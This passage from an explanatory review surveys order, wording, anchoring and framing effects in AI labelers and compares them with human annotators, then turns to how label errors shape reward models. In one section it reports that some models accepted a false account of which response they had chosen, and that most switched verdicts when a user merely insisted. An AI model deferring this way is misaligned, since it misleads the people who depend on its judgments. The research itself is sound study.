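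A newer or larger model can be more biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias score of 0.083, compared with 0.013 for the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so those models may behave differently when developers use them normally.

A labeler can have no position bias on this measure and still be sensitive to order if it favors the first response in some pairs and the second in others. The flip rate measures this sensitivity as the share of pairs where swapping the responses changes the verdict. Among the 16 labelers tested, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one response is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 12.7% on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

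Position bias and flip rate don't always agree. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of pairs, but its position bias of 0.057 would require at least 11.4% to flip if every verdict named a winner. Ties may explain this, since a labeler that often declares a tie picks the first response in fewer than half of its verdicts even if it doesn't favor the second. Small differences in position bias between models therefore mean little.

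Asking a labeler the same question repeatedly does not reveal position bias, because the labeler can make the same biased choice each time. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 and was also among the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with its own earlier verdicts.

The direction of position bias can differ between tasks, even for one model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, the same model chose the same position in both orders for 300 pairs, and it chose the second position in 273 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and it chose the second in all but one, although Norman and colleagues had measured a position bias of only 0.041 for it on MT-Bench. Developers therefore need to measure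 position bias with their own prompt and material.

Small models can still be very inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the answers made verdicts inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen 3 4B and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. A labeler that picked between the two answers at random would be inconsistent only half the time.

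Scoring one response at a time removes response order from the prompt, but the instructions still list the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotates the scores on a five-point scale through ten orders, so that each score appears equally often in each position. It does the same for the order of criteria when a prompt asks for several scores at once.

### Order effects as a sign of indifference

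Position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). One explanation is that a model chooses by position when it has no preference.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue for this explanation. They asked models to choose between two outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking "A" when the prompt leaves it no other way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B" in such cases.

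Their main evidence is that averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, made it much easier to predict a wide range of models' other choices. But averaging would also help if the models had a constant lean towards one position. In the formula with b, a model that slightly prefers the car still answers "A" in both orders whenever b is larger than that preference. The probability of "A" could distinguish the two explanations, because it should be the same in both orders if the model is indifferent, but higher when "A" is the car if the model weakly prefers the car. Adding "no preference" as an option would be another test.

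"A" also always came first in these prompts, so the letter, rather than the position, may explain the habit. In survey experiments, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favored the letter A even when it wasn't first.

If Mazeika and colleagues are right, this order effect differs from human primacy, people's tendency to favor early options. GPT-4o would have compared the options, found little difference between them and given a placeholder answer, so the answer would carry information about its preferences. A person who settles for the first acceptable option may never fully consider a later one they would have liked better, in which case the order effect hides a preference. The shoppers who compared identical stockings were closer to GPT-4o's situation, although they thought they were judging quality.

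The term "indifference" also covers two different states in a labeler. On JudgeBench, one response is correct, so a labeler that falls back on position has failed to identify it. On a question of style, the labeler may have evaluated both responses without difficulty and rated them equally good. Averaging gives an even split in both cases.

### Rewording the instruction

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 labelers the same material with differently worded instructions. In one task, for example, labelers answered yes or no to either "Is this statement factually correct?" or a question about whether the statement is accurate. Each labeler judged every item four times, twice with each of two wordings. The researchers subtracted the labeler's agreement with itself on the same wording from its agreement across wordings. If a labeler gives the same answer 98% of the time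 when the wording stays the same and 93% when it changes, rewording lowers its agreement by five percentage points.

| Task | Possible answers | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Say whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

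Rewording changed about one in 22 preference verdicts beyond the labelers' ordinary noise, and more than one in six coherence ratings. Most of the changed ratings moved by a single point, and grouping the ratings into high and low reduced the effect to 7.4 percentage points. Labelers differed a lot on the preference task. Gemma 4 31B gave the same verdict under both wordings 99.6% of the time, while Llama 4 Scout did so 84.6% of the time, down from 93.8% when the wording stayed the same.

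Subtracting the noise can hide an effect in labelers that answer inconsistently. Suppose a labeler picks response A with 90% probability under one wording and 60% under the other, for every pair. Its answers agree 67% of the time on average when the wording stays the same and 58% when it changes, so the measured effect is nine points. A labeler with no randomness that switches from A to B on 30% of pairs when the wording changes has the same average shift of 30 points, but its measured effect is also 30 points. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues left out results from labelers that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time.

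The evidence for choices between two options is weaker than it appears in the table. Several labelers came from the same companies and probably share some habits. After allowing for this, the researchers could not establish that the losses on the two pairwise tasks exceeded two points, the smallest loss they considered important. Also, nobody independently checked that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing.

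The measure also counts changes in either direction, whereas a framing effect would shift the average rating. The published results don't show how much of the 18.1 points comes from such a shift.

A smaller study by Yagubyan, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, found a larger effect. It used two labelers from one provider, and switching between equivalent instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. But Mazeika and colleagues found that the values they inferred for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across phrasings of the question, such as "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?" These findings are compatible, because rewording can change close verdicts while barely affecting a ranking built from many comparisons.

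### Asking which response is worse

Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, tested framing more strictly by asking labelers which of two JudgeBench responses was worse, by the same criterion, and treating the other as preferred. They counted a verdict as correct only if the labeler preferred the right response in both orders.

| Labeler | Correct when asked which is better | Correct when asked which is worse |
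|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% |

Song and colleagues' figures give a minimum for the number of verdicts that changed, which they did not count. Gemini judged eight more of the 350 pairs correctly overall. It got two fewer right on general knowledge, seven more on reasoning and three more on mathematics, so at least 12 pairs must have changed from right to wrong or the reverse. For Claude the minimum is 21 pairs, or 6%. The true numbers could be much higher, because changes within a subject can cancel out.

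Song and colleagues suggest that finding a flaw may be easier than confirming a strength, or that asking for the worse response counteracts a tendency to approve. Labelers also seemed to reverse their choices less often when the order of the responses changed, which would raise the score by itself. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. The gains were largest in reasoning and mathematics, where a response can contain a definite error, and the researchers caution that the results may differ for creative writing.

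*JudgeSense* provides no evidence on reversed questions. An earlier version included a template whose answers had the opposite meaning, which inflated disagreement for every labeler, and Bellibatlu and colleagues now exclude such templates. The survey of reward modeling describes a related experiment on mathematical comparisons, in which models' answers shifted towards the word used in the question, such as "more" or "less", even though the versions of the question were logically equivalent.

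### Earlier scores as anchors

Some systems have a model revise its work until an AI labeler accepts it, and earlier scores may stay in the labeler's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how such scores affect later ones. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers that GPT-5.2 wrote to be competent but not exceptional.

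Each labeler saw every text under three conditions: with no history in the prompt, with a note that the text was a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was always below the pass mark and contained no information about the text. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Labeler | Change in average score | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
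|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For seven of the eight models, scores fell by more than the variation between texts could easily explain. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

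The drop is not purely an anchoring effect, because the attempt number and the revision note came with the earlier score. The revision note alone usually lowered scores by less than the full history did. But no condition included an irrelevant number, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the number itself. It also can't show whether high earlier scores would have raised the labelers' scores, because all the earlier scores were low.

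If a labeler anchors, its score should rise and fall with the earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this for GPT-4.1 on individual texts. Its score for one summary rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, an anchoring index somewhat below the 0.36 from the wheel-of-fortune experiment. For one piece of creative writing, the first digit of its score was 5 about 93% of the time without the history and 4 almost every time with it, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The second result looks more like a reaction to the text having failed before, although the digits after the decimal point could still have followed the anchor.

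That reaction might be sensible, because the prompt presented the score as a real evaluation. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which seeing earlier scores sometimes helped human raters whose own ratings were noisy. Their own experiment did not include people, so it doesn't show whether human annotators would shift more or less than AI labelers.

Another experiment used real data from a system that checks whether marketing messages comply with the rules. An older model had sorted 441 messages into three categories and got 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages again. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when the prompt left out the older model's label and 11.3% when the prompt included it, a 48% reduction. For the 219 messages that the older model had labeled correctly, the prompt instead showed a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3%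 to 68.5%, and 17 of the 167 messages it had previously judged correctly switched to the wrong label.

These figures measure only the harm from relying on an earlier label, because every label shown to GPT-4.1 was wrong. In ordinary use, some earlier labels would be right, and relying on them would sometimes prevent a mistake. The older model was right only half the time, so developers would probably still do better to hide its labels, but the experiment doesn't test this.

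### Scored examples as calibration

Developers sometimes show a labeler a scored example so that it uses the scale consistently. Lail and Markham (2026) tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* on 1,753 requests, each with four responses, one of which was correct. The labeler scored each response from 1 to 10 and had to give the correct one the highest score. Ties counted as mistakes.

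Without an example, the full-size labeler's accuracy was 71.7%. One scored example raised it to 73.8% if the example was a bad response and 72.4% if it was good. An example from an unrelated category did as well as a good one from the same category. These gains are about as large as the margin of error. With eight scores averaged for each response, accuracy was 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad one.

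A calibration example does much less damage than an earlier score, probably because the example is shown with every competing response, while the earlier score is attached to only one. Lail and Markham showed the same example with all four responses, so the ranking would stay the same if the example lowered every score by half a point. They measured only the ranking, so their examples could have shifted the scores without affecting accuracy. Kapetanovic and colleagues attached an earlier score to the response being evaluated, which could push that response below the pass mark or below a competitor without an earlier score.

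Such a shift would matter to a developer who uses the scores directly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models that agreed equally well with human scorers on the relative quality of essays gave scores up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. It recommends correcting a labeler's scores by comparing them with human scores for 30 to 100 essays, which removes most of the error that calibration can fix.

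### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | Position bias | Effect of wording | Effect of earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in both orders | Cancels on average, but may shrink real differences | Remains | Remains |
| Averaging repeated answers | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Warning the labeler | Not tested in these experiments | Not tested in these experiments | Remained in scores, disappeared on average in the compliance task |
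| Step-by-step reasoning | Still present | Not tested in these experiments | Grew for one text, no clear change in the compliance task |
| Using several wordings | Remains | May cancel if the wordings pull in opposite directions | Remains |
| Removing earlier scores from the prompt | Remains | Remains | Removed |

Asking in both orders is the best established of these remedies, but it does not correct for the effects of the instruction's wording or an earlier score, because both prompts contain the same instruction and score. A similar swap cannot remove framing effects, as a later section explains.

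Averaging repeated answers improves accuracy when the problem is noise. In Lail and Markham's experiment, it improved accuracy and reduced ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. Ties counted as mistakes, so having fewer of them probably accounts for much of the gain. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that averaging made essay scores more stable but not more accurate. The two results are consistent because averaging can separate two responses with similar scores but can't correct a labeler that is too strict with both.

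Warnings had mixed results. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and notes about revision. Its accuracy in the compliance task was then 74.4% whether or not it saw the history. They tested remedies for scoring on only one summary. There, the warning stopped the new score from following the earlier one, but the history still lowered the new score by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning.

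Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop on that summary to 0.63 points, mainly because the average score without the history rose from 4.25 to 4.46, while the score with it hardly changed. In the compliance task, reasoning had no clear effect on the harm from a wrong label. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering by default, was also among the models whose scores fell. Lee and colleagues' labelers wrote out their reasoning and still showed position bias, but without a comparison it is unclear whether reasoning reduced it.

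Using several wordings is the obvious counterpart to swapping the order. If half the prompts ask which response is better and half ask which is worse, a lean towards whatever the question names should cancel out. None of these researchers measured how well this works for preference labels. The closest evidence is in *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026), which tested models for social stereotypes with positively and negatively worded questions. For disability, Llama 3.2 3B had a bias score of −13.3 on the positive questions and 28.1 on the negative ones. The midpoint, 7.4, looks fairly mild even though the two scores are 41 points apart.

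In Lim and colleagues' tests, common prompts for reducing bias lowered the average bias but often left the gap between wordings in place. A better method was to have the model consider the opposite wording, write itself guidelines for fairness and then revise its answer. On one benchmark, this shrank the gap by 92% on average. The method requires extra steps for every answer, and the gain may not carry over to judging which response is more helpful.

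A developer who chooses remedies only for consistency could also get a labeler that overlooks real differences. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven labelers with edits that should affect the verdict and edits that should not. The labelers kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Even the best labeler, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed more than 40% of the relevant edits.

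## People and AI labelers given the same labelling task

Most comparisons so far set a model's result beside a human result from another study, so any difference may come from the items, the instructions or the scale instead of the labelers. The most direct test is to give people and models the same items and change the task in the same way for both. If a change then moves people's choices by 14 percentage points and models' choices by 34, differences in the items, instructions or scale cannot explain the gap.

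Some differences remain even when people and AI labelers get the same task. Human results average many people, and researchers often treat ties and memory differently for the two groups, which can make the groups look more or less similar than they are.

### Rating responses and choosing between them

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for what amounts to a response-mode effect in both groups. They had Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated single responses from 1 to 7 and also chose between pairs. Human annotators did both tasks for 500 pairs. The researchers then turned the ratings into choices, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4. These implied choices disagreed with the direct ones in 58% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 59.4% for people. (The paper's introduction gives the two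 figures the other way round from its tables.)

That sounds as if both groups reversed their preferences more often than not, but most of the disagreements involve a tie.

| Ratings compared with choices | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same response preferred | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, preference in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite responses preferred | 8.9% | 14.2% |

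Only the last row shows reversals. Among pairs with a clear preference in both modes, the preferences conflicted 38% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 34% for people. With only about 200 such pairs in the human data, that difference could easily be due to chance.

People and GPT-3.5 also produced ties differently. People could click an "equal" button, which they were instructed to use sparingly. GPT-3.5 had to name one of the two responses, so the researchers asked it in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its answer changed. All of its ties in direct choices (47.1% of pairs) are therefore order effects.

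Mazeika and colleagues argue that models choose by position when they are indifferent. If so, it makes sense to record order-dependent answers as ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) partly supports this. Teachers had judged which of two texts was easier for students, and when AI labelers judged the same texts, their answers depended on order mostly for pairs that the teachers had ranked close together. But every model was also somewhat inconsistent on pairs that the teachers had ranked far apart, so recording all order-dependent answers as ties hides some differences that people can see.

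The 59.4% for humans also includes ordinary disagreement between people, because thirteen people gave the ratings and a different thirteen made the choices. That disagreement was large. When Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, even with half credit when only one side called a tie. GPT-3.5, by contrast, gave both the ratings and the choices.

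The similar totals are also less surprising than they look. If the ratings were unrelated to the choices, the same proportions of ties and wins would produce 62% disagreement for GPT-3.5 and 67% for people, and the actual rates were only slightly lower. Rates near 60% can easily arise for unrelated reasons, for GPT-3.5 because its choices depend on order and for people because different people did the two tasks.

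The response-mode effect in the gambling experiments also had a direction. People priced the long shot higher but did not favor it when choosing. To show a similar effect in labeling, researchers would have to find a kind of response that does better in one mode than in the other. Some of the annotators' explanations suggest that livelier responses may do better in comparisons. For an instruction with many rules, two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the livelier one, and one of them called the other "boring." The people who rated the responses singly gave the livelier one 2 out of 7 because it broke the rules, and gave the other 4. Comparing may draw attention to liveliness and rating to the instructions, but this is one example, with different people in each mode.

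### The effect on evaluation

The study's evaluation of trained models provides better evidence for a shared effect. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. Human annotators judged these picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

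| How people judged | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The gains are relative to an Alpaca response picked at random. A developer who evaluated by choosing would conclude that choices make much better training data, while one who evaluated by rating would see almost no difference. Both reward models learned only from GPT-3.5's labels. If people's choices favor the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's choices, people and GPT-3.5 may both reward something when they choose that matters less when they rate.

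The margin of error on each win rate is up to about four points, so the 0.7-point lead in the second row could easily be due to chance. The reversal was clearer when the researchers used a different reward model and had GPT-3.5 judge the responses. When GPT-3.5 rated responses, the ratings-trained model's picks won 47.7% of the time, against 42.0% for the choice-trained model's. When it chose between responses, the figures were 43.9% and 47.3%. But this test shows only that GPT-3.5's judgments agree with each other more within a response mode than across modes.

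### Rating and choosing in newer models

Later studies comparing scoring with direct comparison have mostly tested only models, not people. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measured how often 13 models' scores matched their direct comparisons. On an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, the scores matched between 46% of the time for Claude 3 Haiku and 78% for GPT-5-Chat. On a hard set, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the answers, no model exceeded 42%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% to 33%. Newer models therefore seem more consistent than GPT-3.5 when answers clearly differ in quality, but not when they are close. Ties may also explain much of this disagreement. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the term "score-comparison inconsistency" for the more serious case, in which the response with the lower score wins the direct comparison.

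One cause in models is that choosing between two responses magnifies small differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) made the losing response in a pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This changed the winner in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of comparisons based on scores. In another test, the only criterion was following the formatting instructions, and both responses followed them all. Four models gave the responses equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a similar mismatch in two GPT models, whose choice of winner was often unstable when the responses had nearly identical scores.

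More stable scores are not necessarily more accurate, because a seven-point scale can hide real differences as well as irrelevant ones. People may also be more decisive when they compare than when they rate. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, human ties fell from 40.8% with ratings to 30.9% with choices, though the instruction to use "equal" sparingly could explain the drop. Tripathi's team did not test people, so it is unclear whether a more assertive style would sway human choices more than human ratings.

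*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had 20 graduate students judge pairs of answers to 50 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The verdicts for the two orders conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16.4% and 50.2% for GPT-4o-mini. But the researchers gave the two orders to different students so that no one would remember their first answer. Disagreement between students could therefore produce the human figures even if no student had any position bias. The earlier human comparison for ratings has the same weakness.

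### Changing who seems to have written a text

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested framing in both people and AI models. They used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write versions of 30 of them. The 556 people and 13 models chose, in each trial, which of two passages better matched a style, such as science fiction or Cockney. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels reversed.

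| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People's choices shifted by 13.7 points between correct and reversed labels, and models' choices by 34.3, both towards the passage labelled as human. In this task, the AI labelers reproduced a human bias and enlarged it, with every model shifting more than the human average. The labels do add information, but it is hardly relevant to whether a passage sounds Cockney, so this is close to a pure framing effect.

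The original labels named Queneau, whose fame could have influenced the choices. The researchers also tested the models with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found an effect about as large, but they did not repeat this test with people. The effect in people might therefore be smaller with neutral labels, which would widen the gap between people and models.

People and models also moved in opposite directions on one style, which the average does not show. The style bans the letter "e," and GPT-4's version contained nine of them. Models chose that version 29% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 64% when it was labelled as written by a person. People chose it 39% of the time under the correct label and 18% under the false one. Only about 30 people saw each version, so the human drop may be chance, but the false label clearly did not persuade them. A person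 can check the rule by looking for the letter, which many of these models did badly. Labelers may rely more on a label when they cannot easily check the text.

The models' written reasons changed along with their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented alien words when the labels were correct and dismissed them as excessive when the labels were reversed. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by one another, and swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 paired cases. A person who behaved like this would seem to be constructing a preference from what the label made salient. Haverals and Martin did not ask people for reasons, so they could not compare them with the models' reasons. They suggest that models absorbed the bias in training, possibly from preference labels, but their experiments do not test this.

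### Changing the definition

Models can also change their answers more than people do when a change is appropriate. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 people and four models rate news articles for bias on a six-point scale, and varied the definition of bias. "Linguistic bias," for example, could mean slanted word choice, grammar that hides who did something, or demeaning labels for people.

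Changing the definition moved people's average rating of linguistic bias by up to 0.84 points and the models' averages by 1.08 to 1.47. For bias through missing context, the largest shifts were 0.21 points for people and 0.71 to 0.78 for models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which gave almost everything the lowest rating for gender bias.

These definitions cover different things, so a labeler who follows them should change its ratings when the definition changes. The researchers suspect that people rely on a general idea of bias and partly ignore the exact definition, while models apply the wording more literally. If so, models are better labelers than people when a developer wants a precise rule applied, but worse when the developer wants to know what ordinary readers consider biased.

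Wessel and colleagues also varied the length of each definition without changing its meaning, which is closer to a test of framing. Longer definitions raised people's ratings of linguistic bias by 0.26 points but had no clear effect on their ratings of the other three kinds of bias. The effects on models were also small and varied in direction. In this experiment, models were more sensitive than people to changes in a definition's meaning, but not clearly more sensitive to changes in its length.

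### Changing the layout

Kern and colleagues had found that the layout of a task changed how often people marked tweets as offensive or hateful. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4. They varied three features of the task:

- whether the prompt asked about both labels together, in either order, or each label had its own prompt
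- whether the prompt contained one tweet or six
- whether it asked for a confidence score

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 designs, and each model was run three times on each. Median agreement was 0.91 between runs of the same design and 0.76 between designs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Randomness is unlikely to explain the drop, because the comparison between designs used each model's most common label over three runs.

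The researchers compared the groups by calculating how much the share of tweets with each label varied across designs. They left out the designs with a question about confidence because people had not been asked one.

| Standard deviation across designs | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as offensive | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Marked as hate speech | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

The models varied 1.4 times as much as people for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. But the designs differed between the two groups. Some of the largest effects came from putting six tweets in a prompt, which has no counterpart in the human layouts. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's use of the offensive label by 20 points and GPT-5.4's by 0.1 points.

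The human figures are also averages over nearly 200 people per layout, so individual reactions in opposite directions cancel out. Each model figure reflects a single model's reaction. Putting tweets in batches raised the share of tweets labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, and an average over all seven would hide much of that. A developer who relies on one AI labeler gets that model's full reaction, without the cancellation that benefits a project with many annotators.

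Asking about both labels together lowered people's use of the offensive label by 6.0 points, but asking models about both, with offensive language first, raised their use of it by 2.7 points on average. A few models account for most of that increase, since GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B changed by 0.3 points or less. No model had a drop comparable in size to the one in people.

A likely reason is that the models had to give an answer for every label, so they could not tick one box and move on, as people may have done. When each question is in a separate prompt, the model also has no information about the other question, whereas people using a two-screen layout soon learn what comes next. If this is right, an AI labeler would not show the human effect because its cause is missing, and even extensive training on human text might not bring it back.

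### Whether confidence identifies the labels that change

If a model reported low confidence in the labels that depend on design, developers could send those items to a person. Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence cannot replace a comparison of designs, but their figures suggest it can help find the unstable items. If we pick one tweet whose label changed between designs and one whose label did not, GPT-5.4's average confidence is lower for the first about 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across all seven models, the figure ranged from 68% to 93%.

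The models' stated confidence also matched fairly well how often their labels agreed with those from another design, with an average gap of 5 to 6 points. It was a worse guide to how often they agreed with an individual human annotator, where the gap was 16 to 22 points. A confident label from these models is therefore likely to stay the same under another design, but a person may still disagree with it.

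The researchers' caution is also justified because a confidence score can show which tweets are close calls under one design, but not how far the overall share marked offensive would move under another. Asking for confidence raised that share by 2.3 points, and putting six tweets in a prompt lowered average confidence in the offensive label by 6.6 points. Wessel and colleagues saw the same problem in their experiment, where models' ratings changed a lot with the definition but their confidence hardly varied.

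### Telling labelers that they chose the other response

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, changed the record of the labeler's answer afterwards, whereas researchers in the experiments above changed the task beforehand. The method comes from studies of choice blindness, in which people pick the more attractive of two faces and often fail to notice when the experimenter hands them the other photograph.

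Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, participants saw one response on a new page, were told they had selected it and had to explain why it was better. In four trials per person, it was the response they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other response, which confused Lucifer with a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

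That example is not typical, though. Wu had language models sort the 200 explanations by which response they described.

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth clearly defended the response they had rejected. More than a third gave reasons that fit their real choice, so they may have remembered it and barely read the new page. Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task. The result is good evidence that annotators seldom object to a false record, but weaker evidence that they had no preference, because a person can prefer one response for a good reason and forget which it was a minute later. Annotators had also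 completed the original label before the swap, so this kind of error would not enter an ordinary dataset.

It does bear on how much weight developers should give to annotators' explanations and later endorsements, such as those of the returning PRISM participants.

Wu then tested fifteen models on 200 pairs. Each model chose a response and explained why. The next message thanked it for preferring the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Most AI labelers therefore appear far better than people at identifying which response they chose.

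The comparison is misleading because the models did not have to remember their earlier answers, which were still in the prompt. A model that had written "Choice: B" could look it up when the next message mentioned A. People could not go back to the earlier page, and the new page didn't give the response's letter. With a written record of each choice, people would probably catch most of the swaps too. Removing the record from the model's prompt would not make the test fair either, because the model would have nothing to recall and could only judge the pair again.

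Wu also repeated the test with only the letter of the first choice in the transcript and no reasons. Four of the fifteen models accepted the false account significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted it less often, and six still rejected it almost every time. Wu concludes that some models detect the false account by comparing it with their written reasons. The results for the four models fit that explanation, but the letter alone was enough to show the error, so they may also have deferred to the user because they had given no reasons that they would have to contradict.

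In another condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better. The thirteen models with clean data switched to it at a median rate of 91.4%. Wu's experiment did not put people under this kind of pressure, so it does not show whether they would have switched less often.

A transcript can also affect a model in ways other than letting it look up an answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick with its own earlier answer when the prompt included it, but not when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. This resembles people's tendency to defend their past choices, but the model's behavior depended on what the prompt said about the answer's source. A developer can remove the effect by starting each comparison in a new prompt.

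## What labels with these effects do to the models trained on them

An order or framing effect in the labels matters to a developer only if it changes the trained model. Kern and colleagues' experiment shows that this can happen, since models trained on labels from different annotation layouts made different predictions. For reward models, the effect of label errors depends largely on whether they are related to the content of the responses.

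### Random and systematic error

Suppose careful annotators would pick response A over response B 75% of the time, which puts A's reward model score 1.10 above B's. If slips of attention reverse a fifth of the labels at random, A wins only 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 0.62. Collecting more labels doesn't restore the original gap, but A still scores higher than B as long as slips reverse fewer than half of the labels.

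Systematic error adds a term that depends on the responses:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + b × (f(A) − f(B)))

The value of f is 1 for a response with some property, such as a cautious tone, and 0 for a response without it. The value of b measures the labelers' lean towards that property. If only B is cautious and b is 2.20, labelers choose A 25% of the time and the reward model ranks B first. Collecting more labels only makes this wrong ranking more certain. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier evidence that annotators lean towards text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that fit their labels perfectly would keep that lean.

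Order, wording and anchors can each produce random or systematic error. A reward model scores one response at a time and isn't given its position in the labeler's prompt, so position bias acts as random error if developers shuffle the order. A question such as "Which response is less harmful?" could cause systematic error by drawing the labeler's attention to risks, which would favor cautious responses throughout the dataset. An earlier score in the prompt adds random error if it is unrelated to the response, but systematic error if only revised responses come with one.

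### Reward models trained on swapped labels

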